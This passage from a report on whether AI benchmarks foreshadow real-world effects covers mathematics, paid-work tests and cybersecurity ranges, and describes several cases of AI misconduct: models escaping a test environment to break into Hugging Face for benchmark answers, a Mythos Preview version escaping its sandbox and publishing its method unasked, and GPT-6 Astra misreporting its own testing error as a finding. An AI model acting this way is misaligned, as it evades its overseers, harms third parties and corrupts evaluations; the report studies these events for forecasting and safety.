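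Astra therefore scored 97.6% on Tier 4 and 3% on open problems. The gap is partly due to selection, because Bloom picked the 68 problems for interest and difficulty from 652 that were still open after AI had solved some of the easier ones. But the gap also shows that a saturated benchmark is of little use for predicting what comes next, since no one could have guessed from the Tier 4 score alone whether Astra would solve two of the 68 problems or 50.

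### Whether mathematics is a preview of AI research

Patel thinks the change in mathematics is itself an early warning. On 13 November 2026 he wrote that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within a couple of months. Earlier that year he had thought superintelligence was probably most of a decade away. He changed his mind largely because of how fast AI had progressed in mathematics. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and by the autumn of 2026 a model had solved a Millennium Prize problem, on the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours.

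The philosopher Toby Ord had argued that this progress is narrower than it looks. In *Mathematics is Much More than Proof*, he sees very little evidence that AI can "ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematical enquiry". Patel largely accepts this but thinks it matters less for AI research. Mathematicians want to understand and value a proof mainly for the ideas it brings, while an AI company wants a training method that works, whether or not anyone knows why. Working through thousands of well-defined questions would therefore be worth more to an AI company than to mathematics.

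Patel's example is the transformer, the design behind modern language models, published in 2017. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas told him that people could have invented it two years earlier, because many researchers had already seen the value of its main component, attention. A persistent system that connects ideas from neighbouring fields might have invented it sooner. Patel also cites Anthropic's report that Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February.

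Proving a result is different from understanding it. The Riemann proof came as code, without an ordinary paper to explain it. Aaronson (2026) writes in *The Mathocalypse* that he knows of no direct practical use for the October results, but expects that people would find some if they understood the ideas.

The weak point in Patel's argument is the cost of checking. In October OpenAI's model failed to get a result on about 3,600 of its 4,000 problems, and this hardly mattered. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that each result cost between $100 and $1,000 in computing. If the failures cost about the same, the whole exercise cost between $400,000 and $4 million. Lean can accept or reject a finished proof with certainty. But testing an idea for training a better model may require an expensive experiment, and an idea that works on a small model may fail on a large one. A company can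 afford ten failures for every success on small experiments but not on full training runs, so Patel may still be right about the parts of AI research where small experiments are reliable.

Training raises the same difficulty, because trial and error works best where a computer can check the answers. Burnham thinks it is unclear how well skills learned this way carry over to work that is harder to check, but entirely possible that little is lost. In a June 2026 interview with the mathematics educator Grant Sanderson, Patel discussed why real-world tasks are poorly suited to this kind of training. METR's results on research tasks that require a lot of judgement suggest that some skill is lost.

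Other close observers of the field expect a longer wait. In an October essay, Epoch AI answered the question of whether AI could automate AI research with "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise". In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), the researcher Ege Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029, with AI more capable than any human expert, at about 20%. His opponent, Daniel Kokotajlo, put it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

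FrontierMath is weak evidence for either side. Its scores rose before AI solved open problems, but those problems were in the same subject, used the same kind of reasoning, and had answers that a computer could check. Patel's forecast depends on progress in mathematics also predicting progress in AI research, and no earlier case shows how long one field takes to follow the other. If AI research still depends on the best human researchers at the end of 2028, the date in the forecast, mathematics will have been a poor guide.

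## GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and paid work

In autumn 2025, two research teams published tests of AI models on paid work, such as architects' drawings and sales presentations, within weeks of each other. A computer can check a proof but can't reliably check this kind of work, so in both tests people compare the model's product with a professional's. The results gave opposite impressions. On OpenAI's GDPval, the best model did at least as well as professionals in 47.6% of comparisons. On the Remote Labor Index, from the non-profit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects.

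### GDPval: one product at a time

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. From each sector, it includes up to five occupations with the largest total pay, provided that at least 60% of the work is digital. People in the 44 occupations earn about $3 trillion a year in total. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task has a request, usually some reference files, and a finished product such as a spreadsheet, slide deck or design file. A task takes a professional seven hours on average.

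For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared unlabelled products from a person and a model, spending more than an hour on each comparison. A model's score is the share of comparisons in which the experts judged its product as good as or better than the person's. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest score and was strongest on layout and appearance, while GPT-5 was strongest on accuracy. The experts could sometimes guess which product came from AI, for instance because Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

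Two graders agreed only 71% of the time. If every comparison has a right verdict and each grader reaches it with probability q, two graders agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², which equals 0.71 when q is about 0.82. A model whose work was always worse would still score about 18%, because graders would get that share of verdicts wrong. For a model scoring near 50%, the errors in the two directions almost cancel. The corrected score for Claude Opus 4.1 would be about 46%, so careless grading doesn't explain why GDPval scores were so high.

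Patwardhan and colleagues wanted GDPval to give early warning. They describe adoption rates and AI's contribution to economic growth as lagging indicators, and argue that testing AI's abilities directly can show its economic relevance before most companies use it.

### The Remote Labor Index: whole freelance projects

For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) advertised on the freelance platform Upwork and bought samples of past work, along with the client's brief and the files the freelancer had worked from. After adding some projects from elsewhere and removing unsuitable ones, they had 240. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, but some took more than 100 hours and cost over $10,000. In one project, shown in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the client wants a new version of an engagement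 ring with a differently cut stone, delivered as a 3D model with realistic images in rose and yellow gold.

Three evaluators compare each AI product with the professional's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's as at least equally good. The evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but two people who each rejected 97% of products at random would also agree about 94% of the time (0.97² + 0.03² = 0.94), so the agreement rate is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems.

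An agent called Manus had the highest score on the Remote Labor Index at launch, 2.5%, which corresponds to six projects. These were mostly cheap, worth $1,720 in total out of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%. Across all the agents, evaluators found poor quality in 46% of products, missing parts in 36% and corrupted files in 18%. Some videos were far too short, such as eight seconds instead of eight minutes.

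### Why the two scores were so far apart

Whole projects have more parts that can go wrong, but this is probably not the main reason for the low launch score on the Remote Labor Index. A model with a 47.6% chance of getting each of five separate products right would get all five right 0.476⁵ = 2.4% of the time, which is almost exactly the launch score. By the same reasoning, though, agents should fail more often on longer projects. In 2026, when scores had risen enough to compare, the Center for AI Safety found that success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as projects got longer. Agents finished some long coding jobs in minutes but still could not do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music.

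The kind of work probably matters more. A model can complete many GDPval tasks by writing text and code. A large share of the Remote Labor Index is 3D design, architecture, animation and audio, where a worker has to operate specialised programs and then look at or listen to the result. Agents in 2025 were bad at this. GPT-5 completed 1.7% of projects when it worked through typed commands and only 0.8% when it used a screen and mouse. Agents did succeed at some projects involving sound editing, logo design, report writing and interactive charts.

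The Remote Labor Index leaves out back-end programming, where AI is strong, because evaluators couldn't easily judge it on the project's web platform. Its 2.5% is therefore probably too low for freelance work as a whole. GDPval leaves out work that depends on conversations, unwritten knowledge or a company's own software, where AI is likely to be weaker, so its 47.6% is probably too high for the 44 occupations.

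The two benchmarks also use different grading standards. GDPval graders pick the better of two products, even if a client would reject both. Remote Labor Index graders judge whether the AI's product is good enough to accept as finished work. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that GDPval shows how much AI could help professionals, but not how often it could replace them on a whole project.

### From 2.5% to 41.3%

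| Date | Best score on the Remote Labor Index | Model or agent |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 2.5% | Manus |
| First half of 2026 | 4.2% | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| July 2026 | 15.8% | Claude Fable 5 |
| November 2026 | 41.3% | Claude Fable 5.2 |

Many people found the low early scores reassuring. Jones (2025) wrote in *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds* that the launch result suggested AI couldn't replace people at work "if it tried". In mid-2026, at about the time the July results came out, HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds* told personnel managers that the figure had "barely moved".

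A score this close to zero barely moves as models improve, so Mazeika and colleagues also asked evaluators which of two agents' work was closer to acceptable, and turned the answers into Elo ratings. Manus was 98 points above Gemini 2.5 Pro, so evaluators would prefer Manus's work about 64% of the time, although both agents failed nearly every project. The ratings generally put newer models ahead of older ones, which was evidence of progress that was hard to see in the headline score.

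Part of the rise to 15.8% came from better elicitation. By July the testers were giving agents a full desktop with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent that criticised the work until it approved the result or the budget ran out. Fable 5's first published score was 16.1%, based on only 218 projects because US export controls had interrupted the test. *AI打工大排行* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, explains that the score would have been 14.6% even if the model had failed all the remaining projects. With either score, the first rise came in July 2026.

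Grading by AI would have given an earlier but false signal. The Center for AI Safety tuned an AI judge to match human verdicts on older models, then tried it on new ones. It ranked the models in nearly the right order but scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9%, compared with 6.3% from human evaluators. For one bathroom design, GPT-5.5 had submitted an attractive picture from an image generator instead of a view of its crude 3D model. A judge can discover this only by opening the 3D file in the right program, which AI agents still do badly.

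Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives the November score of 41.3%, about twice the roughly 21% scored by Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The increase looks sudden in percentage points but not in log-odds, which rose by 2.0 in the eight months to July and by another 1.3 in the next four. A straight line in log-odds through the October and July scores would have predicted about 35% for November. At the most recent pace, the record would pass 50% around the end of 2026, though changes in the test set-up make this projection rough.

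GDPval scores have become harder to interpret. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 1861 on GDPval-AA, a version that uses Elo ratings. These ratings don't measure how often a model's work matches a professional's.

### Tests closer to a particular job

Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own staff's work, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Graders held the models to the same standards as employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average.

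That doesn't mean AI could do 65% of the work, because Hong and colleagues would have rejected or sent back every product, and the models may have met mainly the easier requirements. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Models generally did better on coding and data analysis than on tasks that required judgement.

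In November Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models, and again none met the standard for employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) gives averages of 82% for Fable 5.2 and 65% for GPT-6.2 Astra. The two models were nearly tied on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so their scores there would not have predicted this 17-point gap. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempt, and they preferred their own work to better work by people.

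No model met the standard partly because of how Epoch maintains the test. Epoch had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try. A test that drops tasks once AI can do them will always make AI look unready.

Agents' Last Exam, by Sun, Han and colleagues (2026), is much broader, with 1,490 tasks from 55 fields. More than 250 experts helped to build it, many by contributing projects they had already completed. Every task must have a result that a program can check, because there are no human graders. Copying an existing game would qualify, since a program can compare the maps and characters with the original, but "design an RPG game with monsters" would not. Automatic grading is cheaper and more consistent, but it excludes much of the open-ended work on which the models Epoch tested did worst.

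Even so, the average score on the hardest tier was close to zero. Sun and colleagues put it below 1%, while PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* gives 2.6%. PYMNTS reports that the best system, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5, completed 26.2% of all tasks and 8.6% of the hardest ones. The same system already scored 82% on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. The job-task results may be out of date, since GPT-5.5 also scored only 6.3% on the Remote Labor Index, where the record is now 41.3%.

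In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) object to choosing tasks by share of GDP or from an official list of occupations, as GDPval and Agents' Last Exam do. They prefer to test the fields where the best models matter most, such as chip design and finance, because AI's effects are very uneven. This approach could detect a change in one of those fields sooner than an average over the whole economy, which would dilute it, but it requires guessing the right fields in advance.

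### Revenue, output per hour and call centres

All these tests measure ability. Adoption is a separate matter, and so is the effect of adoption on output and jobs.

Company revenue is a reasonable measure of adoption, and it has grown fast. The Next Web reported in November 2026 that OpenAI had taken in $10 billion in the third quarter, almost three times as much as a year earlier. Growth may have slowed since. According to The Wall Street Journal, OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months before. Revenue was already rising before either test existed and has no clear turning point, so there is no date from which to measure how much warning, if any, the tests gave.

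AI has had no obvious effect on output per hour yet. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics found that output per hour rose 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, which is at the low end of the range of annual growth over the past two years. There is no sign of mass unemployment either. Berger (2026), in *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)*, notes that the unemployment rate fell to 4.03%, the lowest since January 2025, even though payrolls shrank by 6,000 jobs.

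A fairly large effect might not show up in national figures, however. If AI saved a tenth of the working time in all 44 GDPval occupations, the saving would be worth about $300 billion a year, or roughly 1% of US GDP. Spread over three years, that would add about a third of a percentage point to annual growth, which would be hard to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations.

Revelio Labs, a workforce data firm, reported in October 2026 that worldwide call-centre employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak, which had followed more than a decade of growth. GDPval's first-rise date is October 2025, when its paper appeared with scores already far above 10%. Measured against the employment peak, GDPval's lead is minus 22 months and the Remote Labor Index's is minus 31 months. Neither benchmark has a usable halfway date, because GDPval's best score was already just short of 50% at launch and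 the Remote Labor Index had not reached 50% by early December 2026.

These negative leads are weak evidence about the quality of the tests, because neither test existed when the decline began and neither includes live conversations with customers. AI may also not be the main cause of the decline. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of chatbots, but the Philippine industry association counted about 60,000 more workers in 2025.

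### Missing work or slow organisations

One explanation for high scores and small effects is that benchmarks omit most of what a job requires. GDPval gives the model all the context it needs, and Patwardhan and colleagues found that performance fell when they supplied less. The Remote Labor Index excludes projects that involve dealing with a client or working in a team. The best evidence for this explanation comes from Epoch, whose tasks require models to gather context and use judgement. Even the leading models produce work that a person has to check and repair. Once a model could make an acceptable basic chart without help, Epoch soon handed over part of that job, as one would expect if missing ability had been the main obstacle.

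The other explanation is that organisations change slowly however capable AI becomes. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but think that human and organisational change will determine how fast the effects follow. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials will still take years unless regulators and companies find a better way to run them. In April 2025, before either test appeared, Narayanan and Kapoor had presented AI as a "normal" technology, like electricity or the internet, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. Historical evidence supports their view, since electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy. The most direct evidence comes from software, where coding agents have increased the amount of code much more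 than the number of releases.

The two explanations overlap. Kapoor and colleagues also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks that are easy to check and on open-ended ones, and they report that expert reviewers rejected research papers written by leading agents. The two groups disagree mainly about what happens once AI can do the open-ended work too. Hong and colleagues expect people to hand over each task as AI reaches the human standard, while Kapoor and colleagues expect the delays to continue.

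Lack of ability is the better explanation up to the summer of 2026, at least for the work in the Remote Labor Index. Clients had little reason to switch. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 up to $150 of computing per project. At its success rate of 15.8%, that is as much as $950 per acceptable product, not counting time spent checking the failures. Freelancers charged a median of $200 and an average of $633. With the same limit and a success rate of 41.3%, the maximum falls to about $360, which is still above the median price but below the average.

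Freelance work should therefore be one of the first places where evidence can distinguish between the two explanations. A client can give a single project to an AI agent without reorganising a company or waiting for a regulator. If agents become cheap and reliable at these projects but spending on freelance designers and animators hardly changes over the following year, Kapoor and colleagues will have strong new evidence that ability was not the main constraint. A rapid fall in that spending would suggest that clients had been waiting for AI that could do the whole job.

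## Cybersecurity tests and real attacks

The habits of clients and companies can delay the effects of a new AI ability in paid work. Hackers need nobody's approval to try a new tool, so the time between a test result and its consequences could be much shorter. Developers and governments use three main kinds of hacking test, listed here from least to most realistic: puzzle contests, tests on flaws in real software, and simulated company networks.

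### Puzzle contests

In a capture-the-flag contest, teams break into deliberately flawed systems to find a hidden piece of text, the flag. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of 40 tasks from four such contests. For each task, an AI agent gets a description, some files and a computer on which it can type commands, and it scores only if it finds the flag. Contest records show how long the fastest human team took on each task, from 2 minutes to almost 25 hours.

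Stanford CRFM's *Cybench* (2024) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest score at the benchmark's launch in August 2024, at 17.5%. No model working without hints solved a task that had taken the fastest human team more than 11 minutes. The benchmark also breaks each task into smaller questions, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 43.9% on those, so it could already do many of the steps in tasks that it failed as a whole.

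Cybench scores then rose quickly. TakeoverBench, a site that tracks tests of dangerous abilities, lists 38% for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and 55% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September. *Section 3*, a summary of the cyber results that Anthropic published with Claude Mythos Preview, gives 89% for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, and 100% for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Scores therefore went from 55% to saturation in five months. The statistical forecasts of 55% and 66% for January 2026 were more than 20 points too low.

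The halfway date is uncertain by a few months. With only 40 tasks, a score of 55% has a standard error of about 8 points. Anthropic also later found that its grading had marked some correct answers wrong, so earlier scores may be too low. Scores also depend heavily on the number of attempts. Princeton HAL, an independent leaderboard, lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 17.5%, but Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) reports 35.9% for the same model with ten attempts at each task.

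### Flaws in real software

CyberGym, published in June 2025, has 1,507 tasks based on flaws that people had already found in real open-source programs. The agent gets a short description of a flaw and has to trigger it. Nobody planted these flaws as puzzles, and the programs are much larger than those in contest tasks.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 28.9% on CyberGym when Anthropic limited spending to $2 per flaw, as the public leaderboard did. With 30 attempts per task, at a cost of about $45, it succeeded on 66.7%. An attacker who wants to get into one particular system would pay $45, so the higher figure is the better guide to risk. Claude Opus 4.5 was the first model to score above 50% with a single attempt, reaching 51%. Tech Jack Solutions points out that the early published scores, up to 22% for GPT-5, came from a sample of 300 tasks, while Anthropic's later scores came from the full set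 and used its own tools. The difference between the early and later scores is therefore not a reliable measure of how much the models improved.

CyberGym also counts previously unreported flaws. Claude Sonnet 4 found them in about 2% of the programs. Sonnet 4.5 found them in 5%, or in more than 33% with 30 attempts. Anthropic published the 30-attempt result in October 2025. It was a much more direct early warning than any contest score, because finding a new flaw in a real program is itself a real-world result.

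By the spring of 2026, contest puzzles could no longer show how fast models were improving, as Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview both scored 100% on Cybench. But in work with Mozilla on its Firefox browser, Opus 4.6 had turned flaws into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview did so very reliably in a later test that used the same flaws but removed some of the browser's defences. On CyberGym, which tests models on known flaws, Opus 4.6 scored 67% and Mythos Preview scored 83%. Scores on this kind of test were also nearing the maximum. The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) gives a score of 93.1% for GPT-5.5 on CVE-Bench, another test of known flaws, in June 2026.

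### Simulated networks

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent has to carry out a whole attack from first foothold to final goal. In one range, "The Last Ones", an attack on a small company's network takes 32 steps, which a human expert would need about 14 hours to complete. *Frontier AI Cyber Capabilities*, a summary of the institute's findings from March 2026, reports that the best model of 18 months earlier had completed fewer than two steps on average. Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 steps, or 15.6 with extended time, at about £65 per attempt.

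In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, in three of ten attempts. Resilient Cyber's *The AI Cyber Capability Curve* reports that the model averaged 22 steps. A later version of the model completed the attack in six of ten attempts and the institute's other range, a simulated industrial plant, in three of ten.

| Model and release date | Cybench | CyberGym, one attempt | "The Last Ones" completed |
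|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | 17.5% | | |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | 38% | | |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | 55% | 28.9% | |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 89% | 51% | |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 100% | 67% | Never |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 100% | 83% | 3 of 10, later 6 of 10 |

When an attack has many steps, a small gain in reliability at each step can greatly raise the chance of completing it. Suppose an agent faces 32 equally hard steps and succeeds at each with probability q, so it completes the whole attack with probability q³². Raising q from 0.93 to 0.98 raises the completion rate from about 10% to about 52%, which takes the score from the first-rise mark to the halfway mark. The average number of steps completed rises earlier and more smoothly, as the partial scores on Cybench did.

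The institute also uses a set of shorter tasks to calculate time horizons much as METR does, but for 80% reliability. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in November 2025 the institute estimated that these time horizons were doubling every eight months. Its February 2026 estimate, for the period since late 2024, was 4.7 months. Leaving out any single model kept the second estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

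Progress outpaced even the faster trend, a doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, Sonnet 4.5's horizon of 16 minutes would have grown to about 40 minutes by April 2026. Instead, Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at all six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more. The institute couldn't tell whether this was a single jump or a new, faster trend, because it had no harder tasks in the set. It could calculate horizons only by limiting each model to 2.5 million tokens per task, while its network tests allowed up to 100 million.

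The institute then built harder networks. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a range with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Both models solved it in every completed run. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. Shanklin's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026) reports that the institute had expected the range to last "for a lot longer". The result should be discounted a little because the models ran without their usual safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a mistake in the set-up gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start.

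### Four events outside the tests

No single date marks the arrival of AI hacking, because four events between November 2025 and July 2026 show different abilities.

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to do most of the work in an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations. People still chose the targets and approved the main steps. The campaign shows that hostile users found AI useful for real operations. Anthropic had already reported a criminal who used Claude for a large extortion scheme that would once have needed a whole team.

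In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. This is evidence that the model can find weaknesses in software that experts had examined for years. AI World mentions one flaw that was 27 years old. But Anthropic was looking for flaws in order to get them fixed, so the results don't show what would happen in an attack on a defended organisation.

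The third event was a break-in at Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and data. On 16 July 2026, the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its systems. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) said that its own models were responsible. OpenAI had been testing them, with reduced safeguards, on a hacking benchmark called ExploitGym. The models broke out of the closed test environment, guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to get them. They found and used previously unknown flaws. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) calls the attack one of the first documented cases of AI leading an operation instead of assisting a person.

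The last event came on 28 July, when Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) that Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halves the key strength of HAWK. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures that quantum computers could not forge, and it had survived two years of expert review. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day. HAWK was not yet in use, so the result shows research ability more than a danger to existing systems.

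### Lead times

The table gives the lead in months from the first-rise date and then from the halfway date. Cybench and CyberGym scores were already above 10% at publication, so their publication dates count as first-rise dates. CyberGym's halfway date is October 2025 with 30 attempts and November 2025 with one. The score for "The Last Ones" is the share of attempts in which a model completed the attack.

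| Test | First-rise date | Halfway date | Espionage campaign (November 2025) | Flaws found by Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Hugging Face and HAWK (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | August 2024 | September 2025 | 15; 2 | 20; 7 | 23; 10 |
| CyberGym | June 2025 | October to November 2025 | 5; 0 to 1 | 10; 5 to 6 | 13; 8 to 9 |
| "The Last Ones" | April 2026 | May 2026 | −5; −6 | 0; −1 | 3; 2 |

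More realistic tests gave less notice. The Hugging Face incident provides the best date for when models became able to break into a real organisation without human direction, because both companies examined records of what the models did. Cybench scores passed 50% ten months before the incident, while the range score passed 50% only two months before. But the range result in April showed that a model could attack a whole network, whereas the Cybench result in September 2025 showed only that a model could solve many contest puzzles.

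Cybench's two-month lead on the espionage campaign is doubtful. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September, about two weeks before it released Sonnet 4.5, so there was no lead when measured to the date of the attack. The HAWK column deserves even less weight, because contest designers plant the weaknesses in their cryptography puzzles, and finding a weakness in a design that experts believe is sound is a different skill.

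Secrecy is part of the reason the notice was so short. The AI Security Institute has tested models since November 2023, but it didn't publish its first analysis of the trends, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, until December 2025. The report showed that success on apprentice-level hacking tasks had risen from just over 10% in early 2024 to 50%. Officials with access to the results could have seen the first rise nearly two years before the public did.

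Anyone who followed coding benchmarks and assumed that hacking skill would improve at the same rate would have made much the same forecast. The institute's estimate of 4.7 months is close to the 4.2 months it calculates from METR's software tasks, and Anthropic described Claude's early hacking skill as a by-product of making a generally useful assistant.

### Whether the tests were already giving the alarm

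On 14 August 2026, a month after the Hugging Face incident, Epoch AI wrote that cybersecurity benchmarks had "arguably" been giving cause for alarm before it. Several earlier documents support this. In October 2025 Anthropic wrote that AI had reached an inflection point in cybersecurity and that progress could become quite fast. In April 2026 it limited Mythos Preview to selected partners because of the model's hacking ability. Anthropic reported that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks from start to finish by itself. The AI Security Institute wrote in May that British organisations would face tangible risks "in the coming months".

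These conclusions were correct, and Anthropic made a costly decision based on them. But the institute said that its evidence did not show how the models would do against defended, real-world systems. OpenAI interpreted the July incident as showing that abilities seen in such tests do carry over to real systems. The incident shows that the models could get in, but not that they could stay hidden, because Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion.

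The closest precedent was an incident during testing. Anthropic had reported in April that an early version of Mythos Preview escaped from a closed test computer and gained broad access to the internet after a tester told it to try. It then published details of its method on several obscure websites without being asked. That account gave better reason to worry about the safety of hacking tests themselves than any benchmark score did.

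OpenAI also had a more immediate warning. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity by the agents on 27 June. On-call staff decided the evaluation didn't need to stop. Hugging Face detected the intrusion more than two weeks later.

Harder tests would not necessarily have helped, because a zero on a very hard test is poor evidence that a model is safe. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the Hugging Face incident, never solved the Zero Energy range. If the range had existed in June, a score of zero might have reassured people about a model that was about to take part in a real break-in. The comparison isn't exact, since a stronger unreleased model also took part and the range may be better protected than the systems the models attacked.

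### How testing effort sets the delay

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, offer a mathematical model of how long a dangerous ability can go unnoticed. They place danger on a single scale. The true level of the best AI system is y, which rises over time, and y* is the level at which someone wants an alarm. Testers have tests at many points on the scale, and r(u) describes how well those tests cover level u. A system always fails tests above its true level, so there are no false alarms. The probability that testers have not yet noticed the crossing is then

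P(missed) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y* to y

If coverage is a constant k, this becomes exp(−k(y − y*)). More coverage or a more dangerous system makes a miss less likely.

Suppose the scale runs from 0 to 10, the alarm level is 5, and AI rises by one unit per period. With k = 0.5, the probability that testers still have not noticed AI crossing the alarm level is exp(−0.5), or 61%, one period after it happens. The probability falls to 37% after two periods and 8% by the time AI reaches the top of the scale. When testers notice, they are on average about 1.5 periods late. With four times the coverage (k = 2), the average delay falls to half a period.

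If testers have so few hard tests that coverage above level 6 falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the exponent at the top of the scale is 0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 0.9. The probability of a miss is then exp(−0.9), or 41%, five times as high as before. But if testers put nearly all the tests above level 6, they would learn little about systems approaching the alarm level and would notice the crossing about one period later than with even coverage.

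The periods have no fixed length. If one period were the 4.7 months the cyber time horizon takes to double, the delays of 1.5 and 0.5 periods would be about seven and two months. The example with few hard tests resembles the AI Security Institute's position in early 2026, when it had only two ranges and six tasks of eight hours or more. The institute noticed the jump in April but couldn't measure its size.

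In this model, a test of the dangerous ability itself can only detect it late. Early warning requires an alarm level below the dangerous one. In practice, this means testing for simpler abilities that should appear first. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes two ways this can fail. The gap between the simpler ability and the dangerous one may be shorter than the time between tests, or both may arrive at once. Contest puzzles avoided the first problem, with seven months between Cybench's halfway date and the flaws found by Mythos Preview. The ranges had the second problem, because a model first completed one in the same month those flaws were found. Testing only new releases is also risky, since the later version of Mythos Preview did much better than the earlier one under the same name.

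Bova and colleagues assume that tests give no false alarms, which makes the model simpler but leaves out the risk that people who expect false alarms will ignore a true one. The paper lists this risk among the barriers to effective testing, especially when a deadline is near. In such cases, quick detection may do no good, as with the alert of 27 June.

How long a warning remains useful also depends on who has the model. Anthropic could restrict access to Mythos Preview, but nobody can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. In the AI Security Institute's 2025 tests, downloadable models were six to ten months behind the leading models on cyber tasks, and the institute's later comparison found a narrower gap. The institute says its results can't predict whether that gap will hold for the newest abilities. If it does, defenders have at most several months after a record score before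 anyone can download a model with the same ability.

### The Binance theft and the problem of attribution

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The Record reported in November that the FBI blamed North Korea. The theft looks like the kind of attack the tests gave early warning of, since it came 13 months after Cybench's halfway date and five months after a model first completed most of its attempts at "The Last Ones".

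The details don't support this. According to Futurism's account of Binance's investigation, the attackers prepared for months, used sham job interviews, and hijacked an AI tool belonging to Binance. In *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, published in The Jerusalem Post, security executive Ori Segal argued that the tool was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI. Segal attributed the change to Binance's use of AI rather than the attackers'.

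If Segal is right, the theft is not evidence of the ability that Cybench, CyberGym and the ranges measure, so this report lists no lead time for it. A relevant benchmark would test how well a company's AI tools resist manipulation by outsiders. The attackers may also have used AI in ways the investigators could not see, for example to write messages or prepare the interviews.

Even the Hugging Face attack was hard to trace to a model. When the company disclosed the intrusion, it could tell from the pattern of more than 17,000 recorded actions that an AI agent was responsible, but it did not know which model was behind it, or whether that model was commercial or a free download. OpenAI identified the model after finding the activity in its own systems. A criminal group would have had no reason to come forward. Some attacks that AI made possible are therefore probably missing from the public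 record, and if any came before November 2025, the tests gave less warning than the table suggests.

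## Biology tests and help with dangerous laboratory work

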